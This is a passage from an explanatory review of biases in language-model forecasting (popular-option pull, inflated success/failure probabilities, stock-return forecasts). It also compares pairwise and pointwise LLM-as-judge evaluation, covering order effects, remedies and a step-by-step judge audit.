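The order did affect the scores. When the models gave probabilities first, they predicted a drawn score about 4 percentage points more often, although their average probability of a draw fell slightly. Their predicted score also matched the result they gave the highest probability less often. Without web search, it matched in 62.4% of forecasts, compared with 69.0% when the score came first. As the 1–1 example shows, a mismatch isn't necessarily a mistake.

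### Familiar names as intuitive favorites

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) offers a rough laboratory analogue of the favorite that comes to mind first. The researchers gave models factual questions with four options and measured each option's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. They varied the popularity of the wrong answers while keeping each question and its correct answer the same. On a question about Marie de' Medici, for example, DeepSeek-V2-Lite picked the better-known Marguerite of Valois.

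The most striking results come from a condition in which every wrong answer was more popular than the correct one. Popular picks were strongly associated with errors there, with correlations as strong as −0.89 in one model. But the design guarantees much of this association, because any error is a pick of a more popular option, even if the model guessed at random.

Accuracy is a fairer test, since popularity should not affect it if the model ignores popularity. These are the results for questions from one of the four sources:

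| Model | Random wrong answers | All wrong answers more popular | All wrong answers less popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 41.8% |

Claude and Gemini were about 9 points less accurate when the wrong answers were popular than when they were obscure, but the two smaller models did almost equally well in both cases. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a famous name can be easy to rule out when it has little to do with the question. The evidence supports a moderate pull toward familiar answers, but only in some models.

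Another test compared choosing with answering freely. Five open models first answered questions without seeing any options. The researchers then turned the questions the models had answered correctly into multiple choice, using only wrong answers that were more popular than the correct one. The models picked the correct answer 52% of the time, so offering options can evidently lead a model away from an answer it can produce. Showing that popularity caused the whole drop would require the same models' accuracy on those questions with less popular wrong answers.

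The comparison with sports is also loose. The popular answer in these questions is wrong, whereas a favorite is more likely to win, and the questions have no equivalent of a handicap.

### When success and failure add up to more than 100%

Asking for a probability introduces problems of its own. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 models about 60 situations, such as a student taking an exam. In separate prompts, they asked for the probability of success and the probability of failure, and calculated

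skew = P(success) − [100 − P(failure)].

They call a model optimistic if its skew is positive. Fourteen of the models had positive skews of 4.2 to 16.6 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had negative skews of 5.1 and 7.7 points.

However, the formula is the same as P(success) + P(failure) − 100, in which success and failure are interchangeable. A model that answers 55% to both questions has a skew of +10, though it favors neither outcome. A model that answers 80% for success and 20% for failure has a skew of zero, even if the true chance of success is only 50%. A positive skew therefore shows that a model overestimates whichever outcome the question names, not that it is optimistic.

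GPT-5.4 mini gave success an average probability of 57.3% and failure 55.8%. These add up to 113.1%, a skew of 13.1 points, which Cho and Koshiyama describe as inflation of both probabilities rather than optimism.

This habit could easily pass for favorite bias. A researcher who asked only for the probability that the favorite beats the spread would get an inflated answer, but so would one who asked only about the underdog. Asking both questions in separate calls reveals the problem, and averaging the two answers removes much of it:

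P = ½ × [P(success) + 100 − P(failure)].

For GPT-5.4 mini, this gives ½ × (57.3 + 44.2), or about 51%.

The discrepancy disappeared when the prompt stated the relevant rate, such as an acceptance rate of 25%, because the models repeated that rate. The discrepancy also depended on training. The chat version had a lower skew than its base model in all five Qwen pairs, but a higher skew in all four Llama pairs.

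### Forecasts of stock returns

Forecasts of quantities can be biased too. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o ten years of a stock's monthly returns in each of 500 cases and asked it to forecast the next return. The average forecast was 2.0%, well above the average of 1.38% for the past returns in the prompts and 1.12% for the returns that followed. The past average is the safer comparison because individual returns vary so much.

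GPT-4o also gave a range for each return that was meant to contain the actual figure 80% of the time but did so only 69% of the time. Actual returns were above the range in 19% of cases and below it in 11%, so the model underestimated the chance of large gains even though its average forecast was too high.

In another test, GPT-4o saw 12 weeks of returns for ten stocks and ranked them by how well it expected them to do the following week. Over 1,283 contests, it favored stocks that had recently risen, although those stocks tended to do worse afterward. It also relied too heavily on recent returns when it made numerical forecasts of the whole stock market. A ranking is closer to a choice than to an estimate, so changing the format would not have removed the bias here.

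Better prompts helped only partly. The most effective prompt asked the model to reflect on research about this mistake, which reduced its reliance on recent returns by about 30%. GPT-4o is an old model, but Chen and colleagues found similar patterns in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### What to ask a forecasting model for

A user with a decision to make should ask a model for the probability of the event the decision depends on, then calculate the decision from that probability. In the World Cup bets, agents with nearly the same probabilities bet in very different ways, which is a good reason to separate the two steps.

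With a spread of 6.5, a football bet on the favorite wins if the favorite wins by 7 points or more. A winning bet usually earns 91 cents per dollar, so a bet is worth making only if its probability of winning is above 1/1.91, or 52.4%. If a model estimates a 51% chance that the favorite wins by 7 or more, neither side is worth backing, but a model that has to pick a side can't give that answer.

It is better to ask about the favorite and the underdog in separate calls and average the answers as above. If the two probabilities add up to much more or much less than 100%, the user should not rely on small differences between the estimate and the odds.

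A user who wants a margin to compare with the spread should ask for the median. The mean is the right number for estimating a total over many games, and the most likely score is useful mainly in a contest that rewards exact scores.

Current information also helps. In the study by Schröder and colleagues, web search improved the average Brier score from 0.535 to 0.512 for forecasts made a day before the match. The models visibly searched in only 84.5% of the forecasts for which search was available, so users may need to check that they did. But someone who wants a forecast independent of the odds can turn search off and leave the odds out of the prompt.

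Asking several models instead of one can add little. The seven models' probabilities had an average correlation of 0.94, and averaging them improved the Brier score by only 0.005 over the typical model. Before the tournament, the models picked Portugal to win its group under every combination of prompt and search setting, but Colombia won the group.

### How to check the forecasts

A model can look far better at forecasting than it is when its training data may include the outcomes. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for the probability of events from a prediction market. The most advanced models appeared to be 35.8% more accurate than the small ones, but the difference fell to 8.9% for events settled after all the models' training data ended. A fair test uses only such events, and if the model can search the web, it has to answer before the result is known.

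The test also needs simple baselines, such as always picking the favorite or copying the closing odds, and enough events to tell a model's performance apart from theirs. With 104 matches, the standard error on the share of correct picks is about 5 percentage points, so a model that is right 55% of the time is hard to distinguish from random guessing between two outcomes.

Researchers can start testing a model for favorite bias before any games are played. They first ask it for the median margin in a prompt that doesn't mention the spread. In new calls, they give it a range of spreads and explain that a computer generated them at random, so they carry no information about the teams. They then ask which side the model would back at each spread.

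A consistent model switches from the favorite to the underdog when the spread reaches its own median estimate of the favorite's margin. If it estimates a margin of 4 points but keeps picking the favorite until the spread reaches 7, its choices favor the stronger team by 3 points relative to its estimate. The results of many such games show which answer was wrong. If favorites typically win by about 4, the choices were biased, and if they typically win by about 7, the estimates were too low.

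## Models as evaluators: picking the better answer or scoring each one

Most writing has no outcome that would show whether a judgment of it was wrong, so companies and researchers often have a language model judge it. In pairwise evaluation, the model reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, which is a choice task. In pointwise evaluation, it scores one answer at a time, for example from 1 to 5, which is an estimation task.

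Chatbot leaderboards often compare answers and turn the wins and losses into ratings, as chess federations do. They can also score each answer and average each chatbot's scores.

Both formats are also used in training. Developers train a reward model to score answers, using pairs in which a person or a judge model has marked the better one. They then train another model to write answers that get higher scores from the reward model. The pairs can come from direct comparisons, or from separate scores with the higher-scored answer marked as better.

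The formats are interchangeable only if both reflect the same underlying quality. The usual way to express this is the Bradley-Terry model, which Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, use to analyze judges. Each answer *i* has a strength θᵢ, and

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + exp(θⱼ − θᵢ)).

This is the rule that turns token scores into probabilities, applied to two options at temperature 1. Reward models commonly use the same formula. If it holds, the answer with the higher strength should usually get the higher score and win most direct comparisons.

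### How often scores and comparisons conflict

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, had models judge 10,800 pairs of chatbot answers both by picking the better answer and by scoring each one. They call a conflict between the two judgments a score-comparison inconsistency. With scores from 1 to 5, the judgments conflicted on 23% of pairs for Llama 3.1 70B, 28% for GPT-4o and 37% for the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

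These figures include ties, so the better-scored answer lost less often than they suggest. A pair also counts as a conflict if the scores differ but the comparison is a tie, or if the scores are equal but one answer wins. Wang and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie when the verdicts differed. If a judge always picked the first answer, every comparison would therefore be recorded as a tie, and every pair with different scores would count as a conflict.

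Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested 13 judges on 650 questions with six answers each. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy set, while a single model wrote all six in the hard set. GPT-5-Chat's scores and comparisons agreed on 78% of the easy pairs but only 42% of the hard ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreed on 69% and 33%.

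Feng and colleagues define agreement as the higher-scored answer also winning the comparison, so ties would lower the rate too. A rate of 33% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the formats usually favor opposite answers.

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, give a better idea of how common ties are. They compared the scores of 12 judges with GPT-4's preferences between the same answers. These are the results for Llama 3 70B:

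| | 5-point scale | 10-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's preferred answer scored higher | 50.1% | 61.2% |
| Scores tied | 42.5% | 27.1% |
| GPT-4's preferred answer scored lower | 7.4% | 11.7% |

On the 5-point scale, ties were almost six times as common as reversals. The 10-point scale resolved many of the ties, and about seven in ten of those it resolved matched GPT-4's preference. The table compares two different models, so it doesn't measure the inconsistency of either one.

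### Separating a conflict from noise

A judge's verdicts can also vary when the format stays the same. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran the same comparisons three times and found that Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61% of pairs. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) cites an experiment by Ayyagari in which, even at temperature zero, 0.13% to 9.7% of verdicts changed over ten runs, mostly on close calls.

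A researcher can subtract this noise by adapting the conflict formula from the gamble experiments, *c*(1 − *v*) + (1 − *c*)*v*. Here *c* is the share of comparisons that answer A wins against answer B, and *v* is the share of runs in which A gets the higher score, counting ties as half. Two runs of the comparison disagree with probability 2*c*(1 − *c*), and two runs of the scoring with probability 2*v*(1 − *v*). Subtracting the average of the two rerun rates from the conflict rate leaves

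(*c* − *v*)².

Suppose answer A wins 90% of comparisons and also gets the higher score 90% of the time. The two formats disagree in 18% of cases, but so do two runs of either format, so the excess disagreement is zero. If A gets the higher score only 30% of the time, the formats disagree in 66% of cases. Two runs disagree in 18% of cases for comparisons and 42% for scores, an average of 30%. The excess of 36 points shows that the formats favor different answers.

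The conflict rates in *TrustJudge* include both noise and real disagreement.

### When scores hide a difference

Suppose a judge gives answer A a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4. It gives answer B a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 3 with probability 0.4. If the judge always outputs its most probable score, both answers get a 4. A judge that compares them side by side may pick A every time because B leaves out a step.

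*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that GPT-5 could often pick the better of two answers it had scored equally. GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of answers, both by scoring each answer from 0 to 100 and by comparing the two directly. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied even though one answer was better by the study's reference standard. When comparing these pairs directly, GPT-5 picked a winner in 97.9% of them and was 78.5% accurate. Breaking the ties at random would have been right half the time.

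A researcher who can read the model's probabilities may not need a comparison. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, as Jev does, gives 4.4 for A and 3.6 for B. Wang and colleagues combined this kind of average with a 100-point scale and reduced Llama 3.1 70B's conflicts from 23% to 15% and GPT-4o's from 28% to 23%.

Fewer conflicts don't necessarily mean better scores. Breaking ties removes conflicts almost automatically. On the 5-point scale, the new scores were closer than the old ones to the human-checked scores in only 45% to 57% of cases.

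However, the finer scores produced better training data. Wang and colleagues used scores to select preferred answers for training two small models. Llama 3.1 8B then won 24.2% of its comparisons on a standard test, against 20.9% when the training pairs came from the 5-point scale. Qwen2.5 7B won 18.8%, against 15.1%. GPT-4o judged the comparisons, so the gains may partly reflect its preferences.

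### When a comparison rewards the wrong trait

Suppose the judge only has to check whether an answer follows three formatting instructions. Answer A follows all three in a hesitant tone, and answer B breaks one. A leads by 0.5 on the Bradley-Terry scale, so B wins 38% of comparisons. Someone then rewrites B in a confident tone without fixing the mistake. If confidence adds 1 point in a comparison, B now leads by 0.5 and wins 62%. If confidence adds only 0.1 when the judge scores each answer separately, A still scores higher.

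Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had four open models judge pairs of answers, both by comparing them directly and by scoring each one separately. The researchers then rewrote the losing answer in each pair to sound more assertive, to use longer and more complex language, or to be more flattering. The models switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of direct comparisons but only 9% of pairs judged by separate scores. The rates were nearly the same for all three kinds of rewriting.

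One possible reason is that two good answers share most of their merits. When a judge sees them together, their differences stand out, and these may be only in tone.

The 35% probably overstates the problem. The questions were open-ended, and a more confident or detailed answer to such a question may be better. The researchers also don't report a control in which they reworded the answer without adding any of these traits, so some verdicts may have changed just because the wording did.

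Their experiment with formatting instructions is more convincing, because software could check which answers complied. When both answers followed every instruction, the judges gave them equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons. Other answers broke one or two instructions. When the researchers made these answers more assertive, the judges became much less accurate at comparisons, but the accuracy of their separate scores barely changed, so the scores did respond to some differences between answers.

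This weakness can distort a leaderboard. Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive, and all three rose considerably in a ranking based on comparisons. The changes were smaller in a ranking based on scores.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) also found that comparisons can produce winners when the answers are nearly equal in quality. GPT-4o mini's scores for the two answers differed by an average of only 0.19 points on a 10-point scale, yet it still picked winners when comparing them, and its picks often changed when it repeated the comparison. In the GPT-5 experiment, by contrast, comparisons found real differences between answers with tied scores. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs repeated comparisons and some independent evidence of the answers' quality.

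### Choosing a format

Comparisons are most useful for picking the best of several similar answers, when scores are likely to tie. They also avoid having to define what each score means. But they can't show whether the winner is any good, because one of two bad answers still wins. Comparing six answers in every pair and in both orders also takes 30 model calls, while scoring each one takes six.

Scoring works better than comparison for checking answers against a fixed standard, such as a list of instructions, and is less affected by irrelevant differences in style. But scores are of little use if the judge gives almost every answer the same one. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found that many models did this when judging replies to hateful posts. It found no significant difference between the two formats overall, but when Qwen2.5 72B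 judged coherence, its scores agreed with the reference labels better than its comparisons did (0.35 against 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement).

Comparison can also outperform scoring because the scores are too high or too low for the cutoff. If a judge gives nearly every academic paper a 6 or 7, a cutoff of 5 accepts almost all of them, even if the judge ranks the papers well. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) attributed the benefit of comparison to where the scores fell on the scale, not to a better ordering of the papers. Users with some human scores may therefore be able to adjust the cutoff instead of switching to comparisons.

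### How much the order of the answers matters

The order of two answers can't affect scores given separately, but it often affects comparisons. Feng and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on 7% of easy pairs and 25% of hard ones, and GPT-5-Chat on 14% and 44%. Human verdicts were inconsistent on 15% and 33%, but different people judged the two orders, so those figures include disagreements between people.

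Brocai and Becker argue that many of these inconsistencies do little harm. Under the Bradley-Terry model, reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood by |θᵢ − θⱼ|, the difference between the two answers' strengths, which is close to zero when the answers are nearly equal. Verdicts on such pairs should vary, and the errors tend to average out over many comparisons.

In one test, six models ranked 200 school texts by how easy they were to understand and 200 student essays by quality. On the school texts, Gemma 3 4B gave the same answer in only 22% of pairs when the order of the two texts changed, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4 nano. But the two models' final rankings matched the human ranking about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69.

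Consistency on pairs that people had rated far apart predicted ranking accuracy better than consistency on close pairs did, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.25. These correlations are based on only 12 combinations of model and text collection.

Close pairs still matter when the task is to choose among similar answers. For example, a developer who trains a model on several of its own answers to each question mostly compares close pairs.

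### Which remedies for order effects work

The simplest remedy for position bias is to run each comparison in both orders. Many researchers then count a win only if the two verdicts agree, as in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026). This discards information when the verdicts differ in strength. Suppose answer A wins with probability 0.9 when it comes first and 0.45 when it comes second. If the judge always picks the more probable winner, the verdicts conflict and the result is a tie. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.675, which favors A.

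When Wang and colleagues combined the probabilities from both orders, the share of verdicts that matched the human-checked ones rose from 72% to 79% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 80.4% to 81.6% for Llama 3.1 70B.

Two answers can appear in only two orders. With more answers, researchers often rotate the list so that each answer appears once in every position. Three answers then appear as ABC, BCA and CAB, but never as ACB, BAC or CBA, so the result can still depend on the original order.

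Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Consider, Then Choose*, propose scoring each option separately, keeping the leading candidates (usually three or four), and comparing only those. The method ranks the candidates by score and rotates that ranking, so the original order never enters. The researchers tested it on models set up to return only probabilities, as Jev does. These are the averages for Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B over five sets of questions:

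| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by shuffling the options |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison of all options | 68.3% | 18.6% |
| Average over rotations of all options | 70.3% | 9.3% |
| Separate scores only | 63.3% | 0% |
| Separate scores, then rotated comparison of the leaders | 69.0% | 0% |

Scoring each option separately removed the order effect but considerably reduced accuracy. Comparing the top-scoring options with each other recovered most of the loss. Both steps must be independent of the original order. When Huang and colleagues compared the top-scoring options only once, in the order of the original list, shuffling the list changed 15.8% of the answers.

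The method also keeps weak options from affecting the choice. When Qwen compared a full list of 20 options, moving only the options outside the top three changed 15.3% of its answers, about as many as moving the top three did. With only two answers, the method adds nothing to swapping their order, because both answers reach the final comparison.

In *Prism-1*, Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to score options separately, which largely removed the loss of accuracy from scoring them that way. Their version of Gemma 4 12B was 79.5% accurate, compared with 80.4% for a version trained on the same data that saw all the options together. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 78.0% and 77.9% respectively. Even when the options were shuffled during training, the models that saw them together changed about 7% of their answers after a shuffle. Sorting the options alphabetically only hid this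 dependence on order, since reversing the alphabetical order changed 7% to 8% of answers.

In *Prism-1*, the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Scores and choices therefore can't conflict, and adding a third option can't change which of the first two is ahead. The older *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) found that removing one option often changed how models ranked the rest.

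Scores can be consistent in this way and still be wrong. If a confident tone raises an answer's score, the answer will also win more comparisons. Separate scoring also works poorly for some tasks, such as finding the odd one out. Most of the questions in both studies had a correct answer, so the results may not fully carry over to judging essays or conversations.

### Auditing a judge across formats

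A user can combine these tests into an audit before relying on a judge:

1. Collect pairs of answers from the task the judge will perform. Include some that clearly differ in quality, some that differ slightly, and some that are equally good. Get human ratings or, where possible, objective checks of which answer is better.
2. Write one set of criteria for each question and use it in both formats. Feng and colleagues found that having the judge write its criteria once per question, instead of leaving them open in each comparison, reduced inconsistent verdicts by 16%.
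3. Score every answer separately and compare every pair, at least ten times each. Put the answers in random order for each comparison and allow ties. Save the probabilities if the model provides them.
4. Measure how often each format disagrees with itself and how often the two formats disagree with each other. Subtract the noise with the formula above, and count separately the pairs in which one answer usually scores higher and the other usually wins. Frequent ties call for a finer scale or probability-weighted scores.
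5. Split the comparisons by order. An order effect on close pairs may only add noise, but one on pairs that clearly differ in quality is a reason to look for another judge.
6. Rewrite some of the weaker answers to make them longer, more confident or more flattering, without improving their content. Reword others without adding any of these traits, as a control. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) does a similar test with citation-like formatting, and also checks that the judge still recognizes real differences in quality. A judge that called every pair a tie would show no bias but would be useless.
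7. Compare both formats with the human ratings or objective checks, and choose the one that is more accurate on the kind of pair that matters for the task. If the judge will pick the best of many answers, also try scoring them all and comparing only the leaders.

Repeated runs can improve the final judgments as well as the audit. When Haldar and Hockenmaier had three models check summaries for factual errors, taking the majority verdict of three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points over a single run. Turning off random sampling made the verdicts repeatable but slightly less accurate.
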